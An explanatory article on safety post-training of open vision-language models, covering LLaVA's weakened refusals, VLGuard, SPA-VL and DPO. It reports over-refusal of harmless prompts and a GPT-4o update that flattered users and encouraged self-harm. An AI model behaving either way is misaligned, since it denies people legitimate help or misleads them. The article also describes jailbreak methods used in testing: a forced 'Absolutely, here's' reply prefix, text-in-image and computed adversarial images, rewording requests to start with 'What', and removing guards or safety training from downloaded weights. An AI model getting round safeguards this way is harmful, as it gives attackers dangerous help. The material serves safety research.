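# Safety training of open multimodal AI models before release

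## Open multimodal models and the two kinds of post-training

An open multimodal model is an AI system that accepts images as well as text, and often sound or video. Anyone can download its trained parameters, called weights. People run these models on their own computers or on rented servers to read receipts, describe photographs, answer questions about charts or operate software from screenshots. A model gets most of its abilities from a long first round of training on general data. Post-training is all the training after that, and it shapes how the model responds. Capability post-training makes the model better at tasks, while safety post-training teaches it to decline or safely handle requests that could lead to harm and still answer harmless ones. Developers differ widely in how much safety post-training they do before they publish the weights.

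### How an image reaches a language model

A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and does all its later computation on those lists. To add vision, a developer needs a way to turn a picture into lists of the same length, so that the model can process them in the same sequence as the text embeddings.

A common design has three parts. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, built an unusually clean case of it. They took an image encoder of 417 million parameters from one model (Kimi K2.6) and a text-only language model of 743 billion parameters (GLM-5.2), and changed neither. Between the two they placed a projector, a small network of about 50 million parameters, and trained only that. The encoder $E$ cuts an image $x$ into patches and produces one vector for each. The projector $P$ converts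 each vector to the language model's format, giving $Z = P(E(x))$. The language model $f$ then predicts an answer $a$ from the image vectors followed by the embedded question $q$:

$$p(a \mid x, q) = f(a \mid [Z;\ \mathrm{emb}(q)])$$

On MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with pictures, the combined system scored 56.8%, against 42.3% when the researchers withheld the pictures. But the gain was under two points on tasks that require comparing several images.

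Image vectors and word vectors can differ greatly even when they are in the same sequence. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues compared the average image vector with the average word vector on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was 0.02 at the input and rose to 0.91 only near the last of the model's 78 layers. They measured one model and did not test safety, but the result gives some intuition for why adding vision can weaken refusals that a language model learned from text alone.

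Most developers later train more than the projector. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), on an open model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes four training stages. The developers train the projector alone, then train every parameter on mixed data. They next add skills such as reading text in images, counting and operating interfaces, and finally train on long videos and documents. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the same first stage for LLaVA, an early open vision-language model whose projector was trained on captioned pictures.

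The alternative is to train a single network on all kinds of input from the start. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) call a model "native" if it doesn't rely on a previously trained language model or image encoder. They trained 457 models and found that, for the same amount of computation, feeding raw image patches into one network worked about as well as using a separate image encoder, and slightly better at small computing budgets. Their models had at most 4 billion active parameters, so the result is weaker evidence about the largest systems. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model without separate encoders. Where Google's larger Gemma 4 models use a 550-million-parameter image encoder, this one uses a single 35-million-parameter projection, applied to patches of 48 by 48 pixels. It takes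 in sound in 40-millisecond slices. Google calls the whole Gemma 4 family "natively multimodal", including the models with separate frozen encoders, which is a looser use of the term than Shukor and colleagues' definition.

### From first training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages:

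1. Data collection: developers gather text, images and sound, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful material.
2. Pre-training: the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The result is a "base model" with broad knowledge.
3. Post-training: developers refine the base model, usually alternating between training and tests.
4. System integration: they combine the model with other components, such as a chat interface, web access or a content filter.
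5. Release: they offer the finished system as a service, or publish the model itself.
6. Monitoring and updates: they watch how people use the system and correct problems.

This sequence fits a company that runs its own service. With an open-weight model, the developer controls the first three stages, but anyone who downloads the weights can redo the fourth, and the sixth mostly disappears.

A model described as "open" usually has public weights and little else. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most models that people call open source come without their training code or data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a stricter definition for AI. As summarised in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), it requires weights, code, and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information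 about it, all under open licences. Few well-known models meet this definition. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) lists OLMo and Tülu 3, from the research institute Ai2, as fully open, and DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral's models as having open weights only. It classes OpenAI's gpt-oss as "partially open", but other researchers treat it as an ordinary open-weight model, so the labels are not settled.

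The missing data matters for safety training. Someone who has only the weights can test how a model responds to a harmful request, but can't see which examples trained it to refuse, or whether the developer used any.

### What the two kinds of training teach

Developers use the same three methods to train for capability and for safety, and often apply all three to a single model. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example answers that someone has written or selected. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked better, and shifts the model towards the better kind. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, a scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's first reasoning model, trained only on rule-based scores,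 mixed languages in its answers. DeepSeek therefore added supervised and preference stages at the end.

Capability training and safety training differ in the content of their records and how those records are scored. Capability training aims for a correct and useful answer, while the goal of safety training depends on what the answer would be used for. Someone has to write that goal down as a policy before training. Google's policy for Gemma, for example, covers child sexual abuse material, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment.

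The data for the two kinds of post-training also come from different places. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned their projector on 131,072 conversations about images from 13 public sources, and another model, Kimi-K3, wrote all the questions and answers. Models can write safety examples too, but only after people have decided which requests count as harmful and what a good reply looks like. People disagree about this, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a user asking how to weigh in on a family dispute over euthanasia for a comatose relative.

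Automatic checking is probably the largest practical difference between the two kinds of post-training. For mathematics and code, a program that verifies the solution can replace a reward model, which is a separate model trained to predict human ratings. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues rendered 16,384 competition problems as pictures, sampled eight attempts at each problem they selected, and gave up to half a point for a correct final answer and a quarter each for well-formed and non-empty reasoning. *LightOnOCR* (2026) describes training a small model to transcribe documents with rewards from automatic tests on synthetic pages, so its developers did not have to annotate extra data. Safety has no comparable set of correct answers to check against. For open-ended replies, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), recent work has turned to rubrics, lists of explicit criteria that a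 judge model assesses one by one, and the training signal then depends heavily on how good the judge is. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues also used a judge model, to decide whether two mathematical answers were equivalent, but that is much easier than judging whether a refusal was warranted.

Developers also measure success differently for capability and safety. A capability benchmark typically yields one accuracy figure that they can put on a leaderboard, but safety needs at least two figures, and improving one tends to worsen the other.

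The consequences of mistakes also differ. If a model misreads a chart, the error mainly harms the person who asked, who may notice it. A harmful answer can injure someone who never used the model, while a needless refusal deprives an ordinary user of help. Average success rates can also be misleading for safety. A 95% success rate is useful for reading charts, but if a model resists 95% of attempts to obtain dangerous help, an attacker who tries twenty independent wordings would succeed about once, and nobody limits the number of tries on a downloaded copy.

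To illustrate the difference in the records, suppose a photograph shows a shelf with bleach, glass cleaner, drain cleaner and vinegar. The harmless question is "Which of these must I never use together?" and the harmful one is "Which of these should I combine to make the person next door ill?"

| Training | Record for the harmless question | Record for the harmful question |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, supervised fine-tuning | Photograph, question, and a correct answer naming the bottles | Usually none |
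| Capability, reinforcement learning | Photograph, question, and a reference list of bottles to check against | Usually none |
| Safety, supervised fine-tuning | Photograph, question, and the same full answer | Photograph, question, and a reply that declines, warns of the danger and names no combination |
| Safety, preference training | Photograph, question, and two replies, with the full answer marked better than a refusal | Photograph, question, and two replies, with the safe one marked better than one that gives a combination |
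| Safety, reinforcement learning | Photograph, question, and a rubric that rewards a complete answer | Photograph, question, and a rubric that rewards declining and penalises usable instructions |

Both questions draw on nearly the same chemistry. If someone put the harmful question into the capability set, a scorer that checks only correctness would give full marks to an answer that named the right bottles. The harmless question belongs in the safety set because without it, the model could learn to refuse whenever it sees a bottle of bleach.

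Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) concluded from experiments on 7-billion-parameter models that the objectives of vision training and safety training diverge, so pursuing both at once tends to compromise one of them (*How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*). Experiments at that size don't establish whether much larger models face as sharp a conflict.

### Two measures, and why one is not enough

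The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers in a harmful way, so lower is safer. Over-refusal is the opposite failure, declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, and testers usually report it as a share of harmless requests. Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts to three models:

| Model | Harmful prompts answered harmfully | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts refused | Over-refusal rate |
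|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 of 200 | 0% | 200 of 200 | 100% |
| Answers everything | 200 of 200 | 100% | 0 of 200 | 0% |
| Mostly tells them apart | 12 of 200 | 6% | 10 of 200 | 5% |

The model that refuses everything ranks first on attack success rate alone, with a perfect score. But it handles 200 of the 400 prompts properly, while the third model handles 378.

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Lee, Kim and colleagues gave one model a separate round of safety training after its vision training, and its attack success rate on tests with images fell to 0.7%. The same model refused 73.2% of the harmless questions in XSTest, which only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Large commercial models also show a tension between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Thinking Machines Lab's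 *Inkling Model Card* (2026), which accompanied the company's open-weight model for text, images and sound, compares nine models on paired harmful and benign prompts from the FORTRESS test, where higher scores are better on both halves. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0% on the harmful half and 55.1% on the benign half, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0% and 98.5%.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of measure. On StrongREJECT, another test in the same comparison, all nine models scored between 98.0% and 99.8%, even though some of them were far apart on FORTRESS. The grading method also matters. Lee, Kim and colleagues counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, which is easy to run and repeatable but can miss a reply that evades the question without using any of them.

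### Filtering, training and guard models

When developers describe safety, they often don't distinguish between three measures that apply at different stages: removing material from the training data, training the model to respond safely, and running a guard model alongside it.

Filtering controls what the model encounters during training. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, rate it among the most durable defences for open weights, because a user cannot reactivate knowledge that the model never acquired. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, which develops open models. The evidence that filtering works is strongest for whole fields of dangerous knowledge, such as parts of biology. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, judge that filtering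 does not build lasting safeguards around simpler tendencies such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests, and they cite a test in which it was ineffective for gpt-oss. Filtering would also not help with the shelf of cleaning products, because the dangerous knowledge there is the warning on the label, and a model that didn't know it would be less safe.

Safety post-training changes what a model does with its knowledge but does not remove that knowledge. Filtering unsafe examples out of the training data does not replace it. Lee, Kim and colleagues removed unsafe text and images from their vision training set, and the language model still lost much of its earlier tendency to refuse. A developer's report that it filtered out unsafe examples is therefore not, on its own, evidence of safety post-training.

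A guard model is a separate classifier that screens what goes into the main model or comes out of it. Thinking Machines Lab recommends using one, such as Meta's Llama Guard, with its own model, especially in consumer products. Guard models catch accidental misuse and stop unsophisticated attackers, but as Casper and colleagues note, anyone who runs the model themselves can easily switch the guard off. Safety figures are therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states whether a guard was running. Google DeepMind tested Gemma 4 without safety filters, so its results describe the model on its own.

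Part of the confusion arises because the same tool can be used at different stages. Lee, Kim and colleagues used a version of Llama Guard to clean their training data and to grade the finished models' answers, and a deployer could run the same software as a safety filter while a model is in use.

### Why release is the turning point

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model that it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people download more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI cannot recall those copies. Hosting sites can remove a model, which deters casual users, but copies remain on private machines and other sites. A corrected version helps only the people who choose to install it.

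The developer also cannot see how people use the model after its weights are released. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties of downloadable weights: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run locally, no means of withdrawing access, and no means of monitoring or moderating use. A company that runs its own service can notice a user who sends hundreds of variants of the same dangerous request and close the account, but it cannot see those requests when the model runs on a private machine. Some developers respond by slowing the release. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before publishing the full weights in August 2026.

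Safety training still applies once a model's weights are out, unlike guard models, account bans and usage monitoring, which depend on whoever runs the system. Tse and colleagues call it the only mitigation that still applies, which is a little too strong, since by their own account the effects of data filtering also last. Further fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and people have already altered thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Many users have neither the skill nor any reason to make such changes, so the developer's training before release still largely determines how the model responds to a harmful request from them, unless they download a copy that somebody else has altered.

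## LLaVA: what adding images does to a safety-trained language model

Developers of open vision-language models usually start from a language model that already refuses some harmful requests. LLaVA, which university and Microsoft researchers released in 2023, became a common test case for how those refusals change when a developer adds vision without doing any safety training of its own. Other researchers have since measured the loss of refusals, tried to reverse it and proposed different causes.

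### The LLaVA recipe

In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) connected CLIP, an image encoder from OpenAI, to Vicuna, a chat model derived from Meta's LLaMA. The connection was a single layer of weights, called the projector. The researchers first trained only this layer, on 595,000 captioned images, and then trained it together with Vicuna on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers about images.

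Few such examples existed at the time, so the researchers had a text-only version of GPT-4 write them. They gave it captions and object positions for each photograph, and it made up questions and answers from those. For a picture of people loading suitcases into a car, one question was what challenges the people faced. The second stage made the model far more useful, raising its score on 90 test questions from 21.5% to 85.1% of a reference model's, with GPT-4 as the judge.

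None of this data had a safety purpose. Liu and colleagues list two precautions against misuse: a filter for harmful text and another for indecent or otherwise harmful images. Both screen user input and are separate from the model's weights.

Six months later the group released a stronger version, LLaVA-1.5. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how they replaced the single layer with a two-layer network and added public question-answering datasets and ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that users had posted online. Training used about 1.2 million public examples and took one day on a single machine with eight GPUs. LLaVA-1.5 beat Alibaba's Qwen-VL on most of the tests in the comparison, although Qwen-VL had been trained on 1.4 billion image-text pairs, some of them private.

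The low cost largely explains why others copied the recipe. A university group could afford it, and could change one part while keeping the rest. In a typical case, described in *SVIT* (2023), the developers kept LLaVA-1.5's design and first-stage weights, swapped in their own 665,000 instruction examples, trained for 21 hours on eight GPUs and got a higher score on a popular perception test. Anyone who reused the recipe unchanged also inherited its lack of safety data. One early variant, LLaVA-RLHF, added preference training, but according to *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) this addressed hallucination, where a model describes things that are not in the picture.

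### Refusals before and after vision training

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, compared LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna, the language model it is built on. They sent both models the same text and no images, so any difference had to come from the vision training. They sent 500 harmful instructions from the AdvBench test twice, once unchanged and once with an added order to begin the reply with "Absolutely, here's", a simple trick for getting round refusals. They also used XSTest, which has 200 harmful and 250 harmless questions. They repeated the comparison for MiniGPT-v2, another open model, which is built on Meta's Llama 2 Chat.

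| Model (7 billion parameters) | Harmful instructions answered | Same, with the added order | Harmful XSTest questions answered | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (text only) | 3.3% | 69.4% | 9.5% | 26.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 6.5% | 78.3% | 26.5% | 8.8% |
| Llama 2 Chat (text only) | 0.0% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 31.6% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.0% | 22.5% | 16.5% | 11.2% |

Both vision-language models answered more harmful requests than the language models they came from and refused fewer harmless ones. They had become more willing to follow instructions of any kind. Vicuna's refusals were already easy to overcome, since the added instruction got past them more than two-thirds of the time.

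The size of the loss depends a lot on the grading method. These figures count any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a harmful answer. When Zong and colleagues graded the replies with Llama Guard instead, the rate of harmful answers to harmful XSTest questions rose from 1.5% to 11.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model but stayed at 1.0% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The evidence of a loss on text-only requests is therefore strong for the smaller model and rather weak for the larger one.

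### VLGuard, a small safety dataset

Zong and colleagues then built VLGuard, which they describe as the first publicly available safety dataset for vision-language models. Its training set has 2,000 images: photographs from a privacy dataset, hateful and political memes, pictures of objects such as weapons and cigarettes, and deceptive advertisements. The main text gives 977 harmful images and 1,023 harmless ones, but an appendix table reverses the two figures.

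A version of GPT-4 that accepts images sorted the pictures into harmful and harmless and wrote about 3,000 examples. Each harmful image has one instruction and a reply that declines and explains why. Each harmless image has two: an ordinary question with an answer, and a harmful request with a refusal. For a picture of a woman watching a musician, the ordinary question is what her expression suggests, and the harmful request is for personal details about the people shown. The researchers took their categories (privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech) from OpenAI's usage policies and a Meta guide, so the model trained on these examples learned those companies' broad view of harm. For example, a picture recommending a home remedy for ringing ears counted as harmful because it gave medical advice.

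The researchers used VLGuard in two ways. In mixed training, they added it to LLaVA-1.5's normal instruction data, where it made up only 0.3% of the total. In post-hoc training, they trained the finished model further on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples, which took less than an hour on two GPUs. They also tested training on VLGuard alone and on an existing text-only safety dataset. The test images came from the same sources as the training images. A separate test, FigStep, uses images that contain the harmful request as text.

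| Training of LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion) | Harmful requests about harmless images answered | Harmful images not refused | FigStep attack success rate | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 87.5% | 72.6% | 90.4% | 8.8% |
| VLGuard, mixed in | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 17.6% |
| VLGuard, post-hoc | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| VLGuard, post-hoc, no ordinary examples | 0.5% | 0.0% | – | 58.4% |
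| Text-only safety data, post-hoc | 85.1% | 56.6% | 87.0% | – |

The safety training barely affected general ability. The average score on two sets of questions about images rose from 61.4% to 62.6% when VLGuard was mixed in. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the vision training had already lowered Vicuna's score from 48.6% to 36.5%, and VLGuard did not lower it further. Three people compared answers to harmless requests without knowing which model wrote them, and they had no consistent preference. The main drawback was over-refusal, which roughly doubled but stayed below Vicuna's original 26%.

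The refusals also extended somewhat beyond the training examples. A model trained without privacy examples still refused every harmful privacy image in the test. The refusals were weaker when an attacker used the model's weights to compute images designed to defeat them. These images made the retrained models more toxic, though still less toxic than the original LLaVA.

VLGuard is now mainly of historical interest. It covers models from 2023, and later datasets such as SPA-VL are far larger and support preference training. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) also found that a model trained on VLGuard had partly learned to react to the opening words of questions. They counted those words in the dataset and found "what" in more than 80% of the harmless questions and "share" only in harmful ones. Rewording harmful requests to begin with "What" raised the attack success rate from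 almost zero to 29% with one rewording, and to more than half with three. Rewordings without "What" had little effect. The same shortcut caused over-refusal, since the model often refused harmless questions that began with "Share".

The rates in the table are therefore near zero partly because GPT-4 wrote the test questions from the same instructions as the training set. Chen and colleagues propose unlearning, which trains a model to lose harmful knowledge without attaching refusals to particular questions. They report that it cut harmful answers by up to 60% and needless refusals by more than 84%. More varied question wording would presumably also help.

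### The same loss with filtered data

The VLGuard study left open how much of the damage came from harmful material in LLaVA's training data. Lee, Kim and colleagues designed their experiments around this question in a 2025 ICLR paper. They started from Llama 2 Chat, whose refusals are much firmer than Vicuna's, and filtered the text and images before training the model with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe.

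The attack success rate on text requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, climbing as the training went on. On requests with images it reached 96.2%. The adapted model wrote a fake login page for stealing passwords, which the original model had declined to do, and gave steps for counterfeiting money when shown a picture of it. It kept its general language ability, averaging 51.4% on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages both before and after the training. Three other open models, LLaVA-NeXT, Phi-3-Vision and MiniCPM-V 2.6, also had attack success rates above 90% on requests with images.

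They then trained the model with VLGuard, both mixed in and afterwards. The table also includes a merged model, explained below.

| Model | Text attack success rate | Image attack success rate | Harmless XSTest questions refused | Accuracy on image tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 10.4% | – | 68.0% | – |
| With vision training | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3% |
| Vision training with VLGuard mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1% |
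| Vision training, then VLGuard | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3% |
| Merged model | 0.3% | 0.7% | – | 61.6% |

Mixing the data preserved ability but left the model weak against harmful text, much of which came from a test made of disguised requests. Training on VLGuard afterwards fixed the harmful answers but caused heavy over-refusal and greatly reduced accuracy. To support their view that the two goals conflict, Lee, Kim and colleagues compared the model's internal activations on harmful questions. Further training on ordinary conversations about images barely changed the activations, while safety training changed them substantially, especially in the higher layers.

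That comparison is weaker evidence of a conflict than it may seem. A model that has learned to refuse harmful questions should process them differently, and a large change need not interfere with reading images. The drop in accuracy also comes almost entirely from MME, one of three tests, where the score fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. Scores on the other two fell by about five and three points. Every MME question has two possible answers, so guessing would give about 50%. The model could probably still see the pictures but had stopped giving answers in the expected form.

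A more recent experiment supports this reading. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, gave vision-language models instructions that stressed safety, and the models declined image questions that they answered correctly under normal instructions. Suppressing the internal activity associated with refusal restored the correct answers without retraining.

The over-refusal probably arose because Lee, Kim and colleagues trained on VLGuard alone, as a separate step. Zong and colleagues had already found that this makes a model refuse 58.4% of harmless XSTest questions, compared with 19.2% when 5,000 ordinary examples are added. The choice of data may therefore explain much of the apparent conflict between capability and safety in this experiment.

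### Merging two models

Lee, Kim and colleagues proposed a different way to combine the two kinds of training. They made two models from the same vision-language model, one with safety training and one with extra training on conversations about images. They then averaged the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{safety}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{chat}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights of a model, and $\alpha$ sets the share that comes from the safety model. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the safety model and 0.20 in the chat model. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the merged weight is $0.4 \times 0.50 + 0.6 \times 0.20 = 0.32$. The same calculation applies to each of the other roughly 7 billion weights. Merging needs no further training once the two models have been trained.

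The merged model kept the safety model's low attack success rates, at 0.3% on text and 0.7% on images. It also recovered most of the accuracy, scoring 61.6% against 64.3% for the model with only vision training. Two more elaborate merging methods gave slightly worse results.

The method worked less well on Vicuna, where accuracy on image tests was only 49.4%, against 61.1% before safety training. Attack success rates were also about 1%, and over-refusal fell from 92.8% in the safety model to 31.1%, close to Vicuna's original 27.3%. The researchers chose $\alpha = 0.4$ because it gave the best balance on the same benchmarks they reported, which tends to make results look better than they would on new tests. Merging seems to take little compute, but a developer would have to check how well it works for each model.

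### Why the refusals weaken

Researchers have put forward three main explanations: harmful examples in the training data, forgetting, and the fact that text safety training never covered images.

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 4B on deliberately harmful data. The model's safety fell substantially even when harmful data made up only 10% of the mixture, and the damage was more visible in tests with images than in tests with text alone. LLaVA's training data contained far less harmful material. Zong and colleagues ran Llama Guard over the roughly 665,000 instruction examples used to train LLaVA-1.5, and it flagged 247. These included sexual material, insults aimed at religions, references to drug abuse and prompts designed to defeat refusals.

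Removing the flagged examples and retraining lowered the share of harmful XSTest questions that the model answered from 26.5% to 22.5%, still far above Vicuna's 9.5%. The effect was larger for versions trained with LoRA, a method that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. Their share fell from 31.0% to 21.5%. For plain harmful instructions, the result depended on the grading method. The fully trained model's rate fell from 6.5% to 5.8% when graded by refusal phrases, but rose from 6.9% to 9.4% when graded by Llama Guard. Since Lee, Kim and colleagues also found a steep loss of safety after filtering, harmful data looks like a minor cause in LLaVA's case. Their filters could have missed some examples, but probably not enough to account for a rise of 44 percentage points.

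In *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025) later checked all 558,000 image-caption pairs that LLaVA-1.5's developers used for the first training stage, and found more harmful material. One classifier flagged 7,600 images, of which a language model confirmed 7,111. Another classifier flagged 892 captions. Allowing for overlap, the researchers removed 7,531 pairs, or 1.3% of the set, and published the rest. They did not train a model on the cleaned data, so the audit does not show whether it makes LLaVA safer. It may not help with text-only requests, because the first stage changes only the projector, and those requests never pass through it.

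Forgetting is a better explanation for the loss on text. In the second stage, developers change the language model's own weights using data that consists almost entirely of helpful answers, so nothing in the training reinforces refusals. Lee, Kim and colleagues looked for where in the model this forgetting happens. Earlier research on text models had linked refusals to a particular group of layers, which in the 32-layer Llama 2 Chat are layers 6 to 14. After vision training, the activations in these layers scored only about 0.5 out of 1 for similarity to the original ones. Higher layers had changed even more, so this score alone is weak evidence that the forgetting happens in layers 6 to 14.

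The researchers therefore repeated the vision training several times, fixing a different group of layers each time. With layers 6 to 14 fixed, the text attack success rate was 41.3%, compared with 58.6% for full training in this round of tests, and accuracy on images did not fall. Fixing the lower or higher layers made safety slightly worse. This is good evidence that changes in the middle layers contribute to the loss of safety. But 41.3% is still about four times the rate of the original Llama 2 Chat, so most of the loss has some other source or is spread over more of the network.

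Forgetting does not explain the failures with images well. Fixing the middle layers lowered the image attack success rate only from 97.3% to 91.5%. In the VLGuard study, text-only safety data stopped LLaVA from answering plain harmful instructions, but the model still answered 85.1% of harmful requests about harmless images. Lee, Kim and colleagues found that text-only preference training lowered the attack success rate on images only from 95.4% to 90.8%. Restoring a model's refusals of text therefore does little to make it refuse requests that come with a picture. Refusals can also fail to carry over from text to speech.

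Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, tested whether the gap between image and word vectors is one reason. In one LLaVA model it was more than 30 times the distance between words. Across a handful of open models, a larger gap went with more unsafe answers, with a correlation of 0.71. So few models can't establish much, so the researchers also changed the gap directly. In the first training stage they added a penalty for distance:

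$$L = L_{\text{caption}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert v_i - t_j\rVert^2$$

Here $L_{\text{caption}}$ is the usual error in predicting the caption, and $v_i$ and $t_j$ are the $m$ image vectors and $n$ word vectors of one captioned picture. The factor $\lambda$ keeps the penalty similar in size to the caption error. Adding the penalty lowered LLaVA-1.5's rate of unsafe answers by up to 16.3% without any safety examples, and did not reduce its general ability.

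The experiment makes the distance between images and words a credible cause, but the improvement is much smaller than the one VLGuard achieved on its own tests with about 3,000 examples. A developer who trains only the projector would avoid forgetting, because the model's answers to text-only prompts could not change. Its answers to harmful pictures would still depend on how well refusals learned from text carry over to images, unless the developer also trained it on safety examples with images.

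## SPA-VL and Safe RLHF-V: training on preferences about safety

VLGuard contains only one approved reply for each request, while preference training also gives the model a worse answer for comparison. *SPA-VL*, a paper by Zhang, Chen and colleagues from the 2025 CVPR computer vision conference, describes a public dataset of 100,788 records, each with an image, a question, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Its label combines safety and helpfulness, whereas a later method, Safe RLHF-V, labels them separately.

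### Building SPA-VL

Zhang and colleagues call the process fully automated, and other AI models did nearly all of the work:

1. The researchers listed kinds of harm in 6 domains and 53 subcategories, drawing on the usage policies of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The level in between has 13 categories according to the abstract, but 15 in the body of the paper.
2. They searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, with six keywords for each subcategory. Filters removed small pictures and any with more than five words of text, and people checked the rest for explicit material.
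3. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision described each picture and wrote an easy question that might draw out a harmful answer. A text version of Gemini rewrote this as a harder question and as a statement. Gemini normally avoids writing such things, so the researchers told it to play a cruel and deceitful character.
4. Twelve sources answered the questions: ten open models, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, and the same Gemini model playing the cruel character.
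5. For each question, the researchers drew two answers from sources with different safety records, and OpenAI's GPT-4V picked the better one. It had instructions to choose the more harmless answer, and to consider helpfulness only if the two were equally harmless.

GPT-4V judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers dropped pairs that tied or got inconsistent verdicts. According to the appendices of the *SPA-VL* preprint (2024), GPT-4V sometimes refused to judge a pair because the material was too harmful, and Gemini chose instead.

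The training set has 93,258 records based on about 32,000 images. Another 7,000 records are for validation, and the rest of the dataset consists of two tests, HarmEval and HelpEval, with 265 questions each. In one record, the question is what would happen if an artist discovered that someone had used their picture without permission. The chosen answer describes how the artist might react, while the rejected one expresses indifference to the artist's feelings.

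The chosen answer in each pair is only the better of the two, so it can still be unsafe. MD-Judge, a safety classifier, flagged 11.7% of the chosen answers and 42.2% of the rejected ones as unsafe.

### Direct preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues trained models on these pairs in two ways. The simpler is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for text models. It adjusts the model directly on the pairs, with this loss:

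$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt (in SPA-VL, an image and a question), $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $D$. The model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives an answer probability $\pi_\theta$. A frozen reference copy, usually the model before this training, gives it probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The log-ratio $\rho$ is positive when an answer is more likely under the model in training than under the reference, and negative when it is less likely. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the reference, and a smaller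 value lets it move further.

At the start the two copies are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the implied probability of preferring the chosen answer is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer, which makes it about 7.4 times as likely as before, and −3 for the rejected answer, which makes it about a twentieth as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Zhang and colleagues used, the margin is

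$$0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$$

The implied preference is $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$ and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.47$. The pair also has less influence on further training now, because DPO weights each pair by how far its implied preference falls short of 1, and that weight has fallen from 0.50 to 0.38.

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so values of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, although the model would have become less likely to write either answer. DPO therefore trains a model to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one more than it used to, but doesn't guarantee that the model will produce the chosen answer.

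Zhang and colleagues also tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. A reward model trained on the preference pairs scores the answers of the model being trained, and PPO penalises large departures from the reference model. PPO takes more computation than DPO, but it gives the model feedback on its own answers.

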